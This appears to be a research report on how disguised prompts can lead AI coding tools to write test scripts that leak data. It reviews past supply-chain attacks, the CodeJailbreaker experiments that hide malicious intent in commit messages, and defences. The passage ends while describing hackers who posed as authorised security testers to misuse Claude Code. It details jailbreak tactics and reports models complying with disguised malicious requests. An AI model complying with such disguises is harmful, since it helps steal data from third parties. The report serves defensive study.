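# Hidden data exfiltration in AI-generated test scripts: how disguised prompts produce it, and how to detect and prevent it

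## How a coding request can hide a data leak

Software developers increasingly have language models write their test scripts, which run other code and check that it behaves as expected. A model can write a script that tests the code correctly and also sends data to an outsider. Security specialists call such a transfer exfiltration. *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), uses the definition from the US standards institute NIST, "unauthorized transfer of information from a system". A hidden channel is the part of the script that sends the data out while appearing to do something else.

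The model may work as a coding assistant, which proposes code for a person to accept or run, or as a coding agent, which also edits files and runs commands itself. Agents already write a good deal of test code. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) examined 114,134 pull requests from 391 Java projects. A pull request is a proposed set of changes that colleagues can review before it joins the main code. About 60% of the pull requests that showed traces of an agent changed test code, almost the same share as among the rest. For changes of equal size within the same project, the odds of changing test code were 1.65 times higher when an agent had taken part. Pull requests involving agents also added new tests more often and edited or deleted old ones less often.

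### What a test script does and what it can reach

*Anatomy of a test*, a page in the manual for the widely used Python testing tool pytest, divides a test into four steps. "Arrange" prepares the conditions, "act" triggers the behaviour being tested, "assert" compares the result with the expected one, and "cleanup" removes whatever the test has left behind so that it does not affect the next test. A test for an online shop might create an imaginary customer, place an order, check the total and delete the customer.

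A test's preparation and clean-up steps offer the most room for a hidden channel, because almost anything can belong there. The pytest page's examples of arranging include starting and stopping services, entering records into a database, defining a URL to query, and generating credentials for a new user. A URL and a password in the opening lines of a test therefore look ordinary to a reviewer.

On a developer's own computer, a test script normally runs with the developer's permissions. It can open the files the developer can open, including saved keys, and can usually contact the same outside addresses. The operating system does not treat it differently because it is a test.

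Tests also run on servers through continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests software whenever the code changes. GitHub's *Continuous integration* explains that a project on the code-hosting platform can start its tests when someone uploads new code, on a schedule, or when an outside event occurs. The results then appear in the pull request, and the page describes the changes as ready for review or merging once every test has passed. The script may therefore run and send data out before a colleague opens the file.

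A CI job often needs secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a system), for instance to log in to a test database. GitHub's *Compromised runners* lists what hostile commands could reach on a runner, the machine that runs the job. They could read secrets from environment variables, which are named settings that a running program can look up, and from scripts that the service has stored on disk. Each job also receives a temporary access token for the project. The token expires when the job ends, but an attacker's server that receives it can use it within fractions of a second.

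When someone proposes a change from a fork (a separate copy of the project), GitHub's ordinary pull-request trigger runs the tests with read-only permissions and without secrets. GitHub does not apply the same restrictions to changes on a branch inside the project, where a team's own developers and coding agents usually work. For example, GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that makes its changes on a branch and can run the tests in its own temporary environment before it opens a pull request. At the agent's launch, GitHub required a person to approve its pull requests before any CI job ran on them. That approval comes too late to stop a leak during the agent's own test run. The damage from such a leak depends on what the environment contains and which addresses it can contact.

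### Do reviewers read tests less closely?

Tests can hide a data leak well because they run automatically, with secrets nearby, and routinely make network calls. There is also evidence that reviewers pay less attention to tests than to product code, mainly when both are submitted together, which would make a leak in a test even harder to notice.

Spadini, Aniche and colleagues (2018), in *When Testing Meets Code Review*, analysed more than 300,000 code reviews from three large open-source projects. In reviews that covered both product and test files, 43% of product files and 29% of test files received at least one comment. When the two were reviewed separately, the figures were 44% for product files and 48% for test files. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, repeated the analysis on six GitHub projects and found a smaller gap in mixed pull requests,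 where 35.9% of product files and 26.7% of test files received comments. In separate pull requests, the figures were 39.3% for product files and 38.1% for test files.

Developers often ask a model for a new feature and its tests together, so the resulting change mixes product code with test code. Reviewers then tend to start with the product code. Spadini (2019) reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* that most developers prefer to review product code because they consider it more critical, and that developers who read the tests first found more of the defects in the tests.

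Automatic checks could plausibly also make people complacent, so that nobody reads tests that have passed. Sun and colleagues looked for this effect in six projects after the adoption of GitHub Actions, GitHub's CI service. Across all six, they found no significant shift in attention from tests to product code. A shift appeared when they excluded VSCode, whose reviewers had placed only 236 of 24,796 comments on test files. Comments on tests also fell in two individual projects, Pandas and Spark. These findings are suggestive, but the overall shift is weak evidence because it depends on excluding one of the six projects.

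In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub. In projects with both agent and human pull requests, 71% of the agents' and 65% of the humans' received some review, and the researchers' counts indicate that a human reviewed about 30% of each. Humans working without an AI reviewer accounted for 8% of the reviews of agents' work, compared with 25% of the reviews of human work. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were commands to an AI tool. The researchers did not separate tests from other code.

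Several developers interviewed for *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they review AI-written code more strictly when it is meant for production and more leniently when it is internal or experimental. Many test scripts would presumably get the more lenient review.

None of these studies measured whether reviewers overlook leaks. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since a reviewer may read a file carefully and write nothing. What reviewers look for may also matter as much as how long they look. Spadini and colleagues found that comments on tests mostly concerned missing cases, assertion quality, stand-ins for real components, and readability. A reviewer checking whether a test covers enough cases has no particular reason to ask where its clean-up step sends a report. It is reasonable to suspect that leaks survive review more easily in tests than in product code, but this remains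 a hypothesis.

### The three parts of a leak

To leak data, a script has to read it, package it and send it out.

Reading means copying valuable data into the running script. This could be a password from an environment variable, a key from a settings file, the project's source code, or customer records from a test database that somebody filled with real data for convenience.

Packaging puts the data into a form that is easy to send and attracts little notice, such as an extra field in an error report or a block of encoded text among usage statistics. It can also defeat simple filters. For example, GitHub's CI service blanks out secrets that a job prints to its log, but GitHub warns that this is "not a true security boundary", because a script can alter a secret before printing it.

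The most obvious way for a script to leak data is to send it to an outside server in a web request. The script can also write the data to a log that outsiders can read, so it doesn't need to contact any unfamiliar address.

Each of these actions is also common in ordinary testing, where scripts constantly read settings, format results and call services. The harm comes from how the actions are connected, which may be hard to see if the set-up step reads a value, a helper function reformats it and the clean-up step transmits it. Security engineers use "source" for the place where sensitive data enters a program and "sink" for a place where it can leave. Tracing data from source to sink can expose a connection that no single line reveals. A leak needs all three actions, so limiting what a script can reach can disrupt it. The script has little worth sending if it can't read secrets, and it needs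 another way to get data out if outside addresses are blocked.

### Who deceives whom

A conversation with a model can produce a data-leaking script in three ways, which differ in who intends the harm and who is unaware of it. Deceiving a model here means only using misleading text to get code that the model might well have refused to write if asked openly.

In a disguised request, the user wants the leak and deceives the model by wording or arranging the request to look like ordinary work, such as a monitoring check or a security exercise. The victim is someone outside the conversation, for example an employer or an open-source project that later accepts and runs the script.

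Disguised requests often overlap with direct prompt injection, in which a user types text meant to override the instructions the tool's maker has given the model. But a disguised request does not have to override anything, since a false account of the script's purpose may be enough to get the model to write the code.

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, a data file or a project's documentation. This deceives both the model and an honest user, who receives the requested code with something added. *The Risks of Code Assistant LLMs*, a 2025 report from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that many assistants let users attach files, folders or web addresses as context, which gives attackers a convenient way to deliver such instructions. Unit 42 simulated an attack with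 doctored social-media posts, which led an assistant to write a backdoor into an analysis script. The attacker does not need access to the victim's tools or to know which programming language the victim uses.

The remaining route is through the model's training data. Models learn from vast amounts of public text and code, some of which contains addresses that fraudsters have set up and published. When a user asks for an ordinary script that calls an outside service, the model may reproduce one of those addresses, and the script will then send its data to the fraudster. This can happen even though the user meant no harm and nobody tampered with the request or with any file the model read for it.

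### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, or fragments of text, and predicts the next one. In a coding assistant, that sequence may contain the maker's standing instructions, an attached file and the user's request. Unit 42 describes a setup where the attached material goes in as a message just before the user's. Labels can mark where each piece begins, but the labels are also tokens. They make some continuations more likely, but they do not prevent a sentence in the attached file from influencing the output as a command would.

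In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with an older weakness in websites. An attacker could once type commands in SQL, a language for querying databases, into a name field, and a carelessly built site would execute them. Programmers solved the problem with parameterised queries, which pass the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine can never interpret it as an instruction. A language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions and data separate, because inside it, in David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'".

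Developers can still reduce the risk by training models to prioritize instructions from the right party, marking outside material as data, or trying to detect planted commands. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks it, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C advises assuming that the trick will sometimes work and restricting what the system can do when it does.

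Perfectly separating instructions from data would block only one of the three routes, the one that relies on planted instructions. A disguised request is a real instruction from the user, but its stated purpose is false. A model can also reproduce a fraudulent address from its training data without any planted instruction in the conversation.

### Authorisation, malice and ordinary flaws

The last line of a test might send the results and the machine's settings to a web address. This is routine reporting if the address belongs to the company's own monitoring service and the company has agreed to the transfer, but exfiltration if the address belongs to a stranger. Sometimes even the address doesn't distinguish the two, because a company may use an outside service for one project and forbid it for another. The NIST definition covers only "unauthorized" transfers, and code seldom shows what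 has been authorised. A model usually has only the user's word for it. Refusing every request of this form would turn away a lot of legitimate work, a problem known as over-refusal.

Malicious code also differs from insecure code, which contains a flaw that somebody could exploit but was not designed to leak. For example, a test that carelessly prints a password to a log is insecure, but it would be malicious if it printed the password so that an outsider could collect it. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) complain that writers on code security routinely confuse the two, although researchers test for them differently. To test for malicious code, researchers submit harmful requests and record whether the model declines, while for insecure code they submit harmless requests and inspect the resulting programs for exploitable bugs.

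Neither test is well suited to a fraudulent address from the training data. The request is harmless, so the model has no reason to decline it, and the program may contain no bug in the usual sense. It may encrypt its connection properly, handle errors well and pass a scan for known weaknesses, yet still send a password to a thief.

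## Data leaks hidden in test and build tools before AI wrote them

Attackers hid malicious code in testing and build tools before developers used language models to write test scripts. Three incidents involving human-written code, from 2021, 2024 and 2025, provide a baseline for how hidden channels work and how people find them. In two of them, CI jobs leaked secrets. In the other, the attacker hid a backdoor among test files.

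### Codecov: one extra line in an upload script

Codecov's service measures test coverage, the share of a program's code that its tests run. Once the tests had finished, a customer's CI job could download and run Codecov's Bash Uploader. According to Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021), the script normally detected the CI settings in its environment, gathered the coverage reports and uploaded them to Codecov. Its legitimate work therefore included reading from the job's environment, packaging what it found and sending it to an outside address.

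An attacker added one line to Codecov's script. Whenever the script ran, that line sent the address of the project's code repository and all the job's environment variables to a server outside Codecov's systems. The web request produced no output and timed out after half a second, and the script continued if the request failed. Codecov found no other change, so customers would have continued to receive their coverage reports.

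Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* traces the break-in to a storage key that Codecov had accidentally left in a public Docker image, a package containing a program and the files it needs to run. With the key, the attacker could overwrite the copy of the uploader that customers downloaded from cloud storage. The attacker did not have to change anything on GitHub, where Codecov published the uploader's checksums.

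The alterations began on 31 January 2021 and ended on 1 April, dates that the US cybersecurity agency CISA repeats in *Codecov Releases New Detections for Supply Chain Compromise* (2021). Codecov counted 108 separate periods in which the malicious line was present, so a customer who inspected the script between those periods would not have seen it.

A customer discovered the change on the morning of 1 April by comparing checksums. A checksum is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and with a modern formula even a one-character change to the file almost certainly produces a different string. The customer could therefore detect the change without finding or understanding the malicious line. The checksum of the downloaded uploader differed from the one on GitHub, so the customer told Codecov, which repaired the script that day.

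Other customers could have made the same comparison during those two months, but Codecov concedes in the post-mortem that it had not properly documented how. It also criticises the common habit of running a script as soon as it is downloaded, which leaves no chance to check it. In May, *Validating the Bash Script on CI* (Hu, 2021) showed Codecov's customers how to save the script first and compare it with the checksums on GitHub. This comparison is useful only if the attacker cannot alter the checksums too.

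Codecov notified customers on 15 April and urged them to replace any credential that the script could have read. A stolen key might give attackers access to a company's databases or code, well beyond the CI job itself. Security Magazine reported that the attackers had used the altered uploader to access some source code belonging to the security company Rapid7.

### XZ Utils: a backdoor among the test data

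The official releases of XZ Utils 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 contained malicious code, so comparing a download with its official checksum would not have protected users. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux and similar systems, and other programs also load its library, liblzma. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates the two releases to late February and 9 March 2024. XZ's long-standing maintainer Lasse Collin, writing as Larhzu, states that a fellow maintainer using the name Jia Tan created and signed both. Jia Tan had spent a long time earning that position. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports that Jia Tan joined the project's GitHub organisation in October 2022 and that Collin listed Jia Tan as a maintainer the following month.

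The malicious code was a backdoor that targeted SSH, the standard system for logging in to a computer remotely. The widely used SSH server OpenSSH does not use liblzma directly, but Debian and several other Linux distributions modify OpenSSH in a way that loads the library. *The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains that the backdoor replaced one of the functions that check a login, so that anyone presenting the right certificate could run their own code on the machine. An intruder could then have stolen data, but the backdoor did not collect or send any itself. It is relevant to data leaks because of where it was hidden.

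A compression library has to handle damaged files, so its tests need deliberately corrupt ones. XZ's test folder already held many such files. According to its notes, many were handmade and had no more readable source. Jia Tan added files to this folder that contained the backdoor and its installation script, compressed and scrambled. A reviewer who opened them would have seen meaningless bytes, as in the genuine test files.

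The files did nothing harmful without a trigger. Jia Tan put the trigger in a build file that was in the release archives but not in the public code repository. Linux distributions build their software from release archives. Such archives routinely contain extra build files, so the difference was not suspicious in itself. When a distribution built XZ, the trigger extracted the installation script from one test file. The script then extracted the backdoor from another and added it to the library.

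Someone reading the repository would therefore have found only some odd test data. Spotting the attack in the archive would have required noticing a few obscure changes to build code that few people read, and *The xz attack shell script* describes those changes as fairly plausible even to someone who checked.

It is less clear whether the files also served as tests. Freund (2024), who made the backdoor public in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, wrote that no test in version 5.6.0 used them. But according to later review notes from Tukaani, the project that maintains XZ, the XZ test script automatically picks up files added to the folder and tries to decompress them. If so, the files were used for some real testing while also carrying the backdoor.

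Andres Freund found the backdoor because it slowed SSH logins. Over several weeks, Freund had noticed these logins using a lot of processor time on machines running a development version of Debian, and had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects memory mistakes. A login attempt under a non-existent user name took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 seconds with the backdoored one. Freund traced the delay to liblzma, where the malicious code was searching through tables of function names in memory.

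The Valgrind errors were a problem for the attacker too, so version 5.6.1 included replacement test files that fixed the fault in the backdoor. Jia Tan wrote in the accompanying note that the original files had been made with random data and that the new ones would be easier to reproduce.

Freund published the findings on 29 March, about a month after the first affected release. Few distributions had adopted either version by then, and most of those had done so only in pre-release systems. The discovery depended on his investigating a half-second delay, a side effect that another backdoor might not have.

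### tj-actions/changed-files: secrets in the build log

A GitHub action is a ready-made component that a CI job can use. The action tj-actions/changed-files lists the files that a proposed change affects. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) reports that more than 23,000 repositories used it. At 16:57 UTC on 14 March 2025, an attacker pointed the action's version labels to malicious code. There were 361 of these labels, according to *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised* (Esler, 2025). A project that requested the same version as before could therefore receive the attacker's code.

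The malicious code downloaded a second script, which searched the memory of the program running the CI job for secrets. The script printed them to the job's log in encoded form, so GitHub's log filter did not catch them. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) told affected organisations to look for text put through the same encoding twice.

The secrets leaked through the project's logs, which anyone can read if the project is public, so the attacker did not need a server to receive them. StepSecurity, the company that discovered the attack, later reported no evidence that the secrets were sent to any remote destination (Security Affairs, *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*).

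Network traffic nevertheless exposed the attack. StepSecurity's Harden-Runner tool, which monitors the addresses that CI jobs contact, raised an alarm when an unexpected one appeared. The advisory at GCVE, a vulnerability database, identifies it as a GitHub address for sharing code snippets. The job had contacted it to download the memory-reading script. No secrets travelled over that connection, so a tool that checked only for secrets in outgoing traffic would have missed it. A list of known malicious addresses would probably not have helped either, since the address belonged to GitHub and was suspicious only because the job did not normally use it.

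The leak was much smaller than one would expect from the number of users. GitGuardian, a company that searches for exposed secrets, found 1,104 runs of potentially affected jobs during the attack, and 276 of them showed signs of it. The logs exposed 603 secrets. Owners had already deleted the logs of 256 runs, so the true total may be higher. SC Media UK reports that the security company Endor Labs also found a limited leak, with secrets exposed in 218 repositories.

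Of the 603 secrets, 466 were the temporary GitHub tokens that each job receives. These stop working when the job ends, and GitGuardian thinks the attacker probably could not collect them from the logs fast enough to make much use of them. The logs also contained longer-lived credentials, including keys to Amazon's cloud service, which anyone who found them could use until the owner cancelled them. Only 1% of the leaked secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them.

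The public leak was the last stage of a longer operation. *GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack* (Gil, Hahami and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to December 2024, when the attacker proposed a change to a build file in a project belonging to SpotBugs, a bug-finding tool for Java. The project's CI job then ran the altered file. The job used a trigger that exposes secrets to changes from forks, which GitHub's ordinary pull request trigger does not do. The attacker obtained a maintainer's access token and used it to reach further projects, collecting new tokens along the way.

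At one of those projects, the attacker used another method that needed no outside server. A malicious job encrypted the project's secrets and saved them as a build artifact, a file that the CI service stores for later download. Unlike the tj-actions logs, the artifact was useful only to the attacker, who held the decryption key.

Gil and colleagues also found that the attacker had first aimed a special version of the tj-actions code at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. That code obtained a token for one of Coinbase's open-source projects at 15:10 UTC on 14 March. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, which removed the affected job at 16:37 and later said the attack had done no damage. Twenty minutes after the removal, the attacker changed all the version labels. Gil and colleagues could not explain why an attacker who had worked carefully for months would then print secrets where everyone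 could see them.

### What exposed each attack

An integrity check exposed the Codecov leak, slow performance exposed the XZ backdoor, and unusual traffic exposed the tj-actions attack. No reviewer brought any of them to public attention by spotting the malicious code before it ran. Each method can also miss attacks, as the other cases show.

Integrity checks detect changes to a known original. They worked against Codecov's attacker, who had altered a genuine script, but would not have caught XZ, whose official releases were malicious. Checking XZ would have meant comparing the release archive with the repository and explaining every difference. Projects using tj-actions could have protected themselves by pinning the action, which means requesting one exact version by an identifier calculated from its contents. A pinned job would have kept running the old code when the attacker moved the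 labels. GitGuardian examined changes that mentioned the action and found that only 30% pinned it.

Traffic monitoring would probably have caught the Codecov leak much earlier, because the altered uploader contacted an unfamiliar server every time it ran. It would have worked less well against the XZ backdoor, which was triggered by an attacker logging in and didn't need to contact an outside server. A slowdown would have been unlikely to reveal the Codecov leak, since few people would notice an extra half-second in a CI job.

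StepSecurity reported the mass tj-actions attack on the day it happened, while the XZ backdoor went unreported for about a month and the Codecov leak for two. This favours continuous automatic monitoring over waiting for somebody to notice a problem. But these are only three cases, and all of them were eventually discovered, so they cannot show how often any of these methods misses an attack.

All three methods work less well on a test script that a model has just written. There is no trusted original to compare it with, so a checksum can show whether someone altered the script after approval but not whether it was safe to approve. Nobody yet knows how long the script should take or which addresses it normally contacts. The team has to read the script to work out what it should do, or limit in advance which outside addresses it may contact (egress control). Even a script that can't contact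 any outside address may leak data through a public log or a downloadable artifact.

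## Harmful intent placed outside the instruction: the CodeJailbreaker experiments

People wrote the malicious code in the Codecov, XZ and tj-actions attacks. Anyone who wants a language model to write such code must first get past its safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to do this. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a jailbreak for code generation that they named CodeJailbreaker.

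The CodeJailbreaker experiments began with a hypothesis about how models learn to refuse. In typical safety-training examples, the user openly asks for something objectionable and the model declines. A model trained on many such examples may learn to judge the instruction and give less weight to the rest of the prompt. If so, the model might follow a harmless instruction even when the accompanying text describes a harmful purpose.

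CodeJailbreaker puts the harmful purpose in a commit message. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code, and its message describes what changed and why. The instruction was to carry out what looked like routine maintenance, while the commit message described the malicious function the new code should have. The message was in plain language, so a person reading the whole prompt would have understood the purpose. Since the user writes both parts, this is a disguised request and not an indirect prompt injection.

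### The requests and the models

The harmful requests came from RMCBench, a 2024 collection for testing whether models resist requests for malicious code. Its makers gathered malicious code from 392 popular GitHub repositories, found by searching for keywords such as "malware". ChatGPT summarised what each piece of code did, and two researchers checked and reworded the summaries.

Ouyang and colleagues used 282 of these requests in three tasks. In text-to-code (182 requests), the model writes a program from a description. In function-level completion (36 requests), it receives the opening line of a function and writes the rest. In block-level completion (64 requests), it fills a gap in otherwise finished code.

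Five of the seven models were general-purpose: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, Qwen-plus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0. The other two, CodeLlama-13B and DeepSeek-Coder-7B, were small and specialised in code. All seven dated from 2023 or 2024. For comparison, the researchers also gave each model RMCBench's explicit requests, which state the harmful function in the instruction. In text-to-code, they also tested these requests with a popular jailbreak text added.

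### What the two scores count

An automated judge first labelled every response good, bad or unclear. "Good" meant that the model refused, "bad" that it did not refuse and at least tried to comply, and "unclear" that the response was blank, garbled or off topic. The attack success rate is the percentage of all responses labelled bad. Unclear responses count as failed attacks, so subtracting this rate from 100 can overstate how often a model refused.

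The malicious ratio is the percentage of all responses that were labelled bad and contained code matching the harmful description. Both measures are percentages of all responses, so one can be subtracted from the other.

In text-to-code, CodeJailbreaker's average attack success rate was 79.12% and its average malicious ratio 64.76%. Seven models answering 182 requests gave 1,274 responses, so the percentages correspond to about 1,008 bad responses, of which about 825 (82%) contained code that matched the request. In the remaining 183 or so, the model went along with the request but did not produce the requested code. Ouyang and colleagues show a supposed Trojan horse that only opened a calculator or a text editor, and a spyware function containing only a comment marking where the code should go.

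The judge was DeepSeek-V3, which was also one of the seven models under test. Two of the researchers checked it by classifying 91 of the 1,680 bad responses by hand, and the judge agreed with them on 94.5%. This supports the judge's split between matching and useless code, but it is weak evidence for the earlier step of separating refusals from compliance, because the sample contained only responses that the judge had already labelled bad. The judge also read the code without running it, so a high malicious ratio does not show that the programs would have run.

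### Results by model and task

Each cell below gives the attack success rate and then the malicious ratio, both in per cent. "Disguised" refers to CodeJailbreaker and "explicit" to RMCBench's original requests.

| Model | Text-to-code, disguised | Text-to-code, explicit | Function, disguised | Function, explicit | Block, disguised | Block, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 93 / 81 | 62 / 58 | 97 / 92 | 78 / 72 | 98 / 81 | 100 / 86 |
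| GPT-4 | 81 / 65 | 36 / 30 | 100 / 92 | 83 / 69 | 100 / 83 | 100 / 77 |
| Qwen-plus | 91 / 77 | 34 / 32 | 100 / 92 | 56 / 47 | 100 / 81 | 94 / 73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82 / 77 | 53 / 50 | 94 / 89 | 69 / 61 | 100 / 86 | 95 / 80 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93 / 82 | 73 / 68 | 94 / 89 | 86 / 78 | 100 / 78 | 98 / 69 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 45 / 19 | 50 / 31 | 81 / 61 | 81 / 64 | 94 / 72 | 92 / 72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 68 / 51 | 37 / 30 | 78 / 67 | 75 / 58 | 95 / 73 | 94 / 67 |
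| Average | 79 / 65 | 49 / 43 | 92 / 83 | 75 / 64 | 98 / 79 | 96 / 75 |

The disguise made the most difference in text-to-code, where it raised the average attack success rate by 30 percentage points from the 49% for explicit requests. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a 60% improvement, which is the increase relative to that 49%. The rate changed most for Qwen-plus and GPT-4.

Adding the popular jailbreak text to explicit requests gave averages of 52% and 48%, with large differences between models. The attack success rate with this text was 97% on Gemini 2.0 but 23% on GPT-4, where it was lower than for the explicit request alone. The text also produced a higher malicious ratio than CodeJailbreaker on DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-plus and Gemini 2.0. CodeJailbreaker's advantage was therefore its fairly consistent performance across the general-purpose models.

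The two code models were harder to jailbreak in text-to-code, and CodeLlama complied slightly less often with disguised requests than with explicit ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that code models may have had special safety measures. They note that these two models gave 97 empty implementations, like the spyware function with only a comment in it, compared with 16 from the five general-purpose models. But the two code models are small, and may have been less able to follow a long prompt or write the program. They also both complied with more than 90% of the block-level requests, which would be surprising if they had strong protection against writing malicious code.

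In block-level completion, explicit requests already succeeded 96% of the time, which left little room for the disguise to increase the success rate. Each request accounts for 1.6 points of a model's score in that task and 2.8 points in function-level completion, so small differences between models in either task mean little.

### Did the models judge only the instruction?

The text-to-code results fit the hypothesis but do not isolate the cause. CodeJailbreaker's prompts moved the harmful purpose into the commit message, but they also gave the model a role and specified the form of its answer. The experiments did not test these changes separately.

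The block-level results suggest that the surrounding code also affects whether models refuse. The models seldom refused to fill a gap in malicious code, even when the instruction stated the harmful purpose. Results were similar in JAWS-Bench, a 2025 test of coding agents that Young and Moody summarise. The agents accepted 61% of RMCBench's text-to-code requests in an empty workspace. Attacks succeeded about 71% of the time when the agent had to complete a partly written malicious file, and about 75% of the time when the malicious project had several files.

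A possible explanation comes from research on models' internal activity, which has identified patterns that accompany harmful prompts and others that accompany refusal. *HARC* (2026) compared how several jailbreaks affect these patterns while the model reads a prompt. DAN, a role-play jailbreak, weakened the refusal pattern but left the harmfulness pattern intact. CodeAttack, which rewrites a harmful request as a coding problem, weakened both, so the prompt looked much like a harmless one. CodeAttack is a different method from CodeJailbreaker, but the finding raises the possibility that a model does not detect the harm in a request presented as code.

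OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a related weakness in the company's own models. Refusal training had taught them to decide whether to answer based on the intent a prompt seemed to express. The model o3 fully answered a neutrally worded technical question about igniting pyrotechnic material but refused a blunter request for the same information. In that example the neutral wording hid the intent, whereas CodeJailbreaker states it outside the instruction. Both cases suggest that training a model to react to openly stated bad intent leaves gaps.

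### Would the same disguise produce a leaking test?

Requests for test scripts also tend to include project text, such as commit messages, comments and existing tests, that describes what the code should do. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026) found that such text can strongly influence a model. When ten open-weight models received harmless requests along with code that contained insecure instructions, 77% to 92% of their completions had a security weakness of at least medium severity, compared with 2% to 5% without those instructions. The experiment did not measure how often the models would refuse malicious requests. Developers also often ask a model to add tests to an existing file, which resembles the completion tasks in which Ouyang and colleagues saw the fewest refusals.

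Applying the CodeJailbreaker scores to tests that leak data is still a guess, because Ouyang and colleagues did not study test-script generation or report exfiltration as a separate category. The closest of RMCBench's 11 categories is spyware, which had the highest scores, with an attack success rate of 94% and a malicious ratio of 89%. Adware had the lowest attack success rate, at 75%, and a malicious ratio of 41%. Spyware gathers information and often sends it to someone, but the scores do not measure how many of the generated programs could send data out.

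The finished code also had a different purpose from that of a leaking test. CodeJailbreaker hides the request's malicious intent from the model, and the user receives a malicious program. A leaking test must also do its stated job and look innocent to a colleague who reviews it, and the experiments measured neither.

RMCBench's requests describe recognisably malicious functions, so the harmful purpose was still in the prompt for the model to detect. A request for a leaking test, one that reports its results and settings to a web address, need not mention anything malicious. Models would probably refuse it less often, although the CodeJailbreaker results cannot confirm that.

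### Newer models and defences

*Smoke and Mirrors* (2026) was scheduled for presentation at ICSE, a software engineering conference, on 15 April 2026, according to its programme entry. The models it tested were old by then, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2026.

The nearest evidence comes from Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*. Between April and June 2026, they tested two of Anthropic's Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5) and two of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash) inside GitHub's Copilot coding tool. They put 204 harmful requests to each model, or 816 attempts per method. Asking directly in the chat, placing the request in a data file, and presenting it as a single code-fixing task each succeeded 8 times.

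Merely moving a harmful request out of the chat message therefore did not help an attacker against these models. This is some evidence that the models resisted the simplest form of the trick, though Kumar and Maple did not try commit messages and used different requests. But when Kumar and Maple spread the work over a longer programming task with many turns, all 816 attempts produced harmful answers, as two experts confirmed. A model's refusal of a single disguised prompt therefore does not reliably predict how it will behave as a coding agent.

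Ouyang and colleagues did not test any defences. They call for safety training that covers implicit malicious intent. They also suggest that developers study why code models so often returned empty implementations, in case this reflects a useful safeguard. Later researchers have developed three more specific approaches.

One approach is to include disguised requests in the training. *PurpCode* (2025), a safety-training method for code models, added about 33,500 jailbreak prompts because some of its training prompts revealed malicious intent too plainly. Of these, 17,500 were requests for help with malicious activity, and the rest were attempts to induce vulnerable code. About 6,500 ran over several turns. Such training addresses the gap that Ouyang and colleagues proposed, but a model may still fail on a disguise unlike those in its training.

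Another approach is to clean the surrounding code before the model reads it. *CodeSentinel* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that looks for suspicious comments, text strings, names and decoy code, and removes or neutralises them. The paper mentions CodeJailbreaker but tests the filter on six other attacks. On GPT-5.1-Codex-mini, the filter cut the attack success rate from 18.3% to 5.8%. It treats the developer's prompt as trustworthy, which makes sense when an outsider has tampered with a file. In a disguised request, the developer is the attacker, so the company running the model would have to check the user's text as well.

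For GPT-5, OpenAI trained the model on the safety of its answer instead of the apparent intent of the request. Yuan and colleagues scored each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, and multiplied the two scores to get the reward. A clearly unsafe answer therefore got a reward of zero, however innocent the request sounded. In a controlled comparison, this method made the model safer than refusal training did on ambiguous prompts, and about equally safe on openly malicious ones.

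In principle, this is a good defence against CodeJailbreaker, since malware is harmful wherever the prompt describes it. It would help less with a test that leaks data, because its code may look just like the code for an authorised report.

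## Posing as an authorised security tester: the 2025 espionage campaign

A user can also make a harmful request look legitimate by claiming to have permission. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes hackers who told Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They used it to break into organisations and steal data. Their software also divided each intrusion into small technical tasks. Anthropic mentions no leaking test scripts, because Claude took the data directly from the victims' systems. But someone who wants a leaking test script could use the same lie and the same division of work.

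### How the campaign worked

Companies often pay security specialists to attack their systems with real attack methods and report the weaknesses, a service called penetration testing. The hackers claimed to be doing this work, and most of their tools were ordinary open-source programs for penetration testing. They built a framework that connected these programs to several instances of Claude Code, handed out tasks and collected the results.

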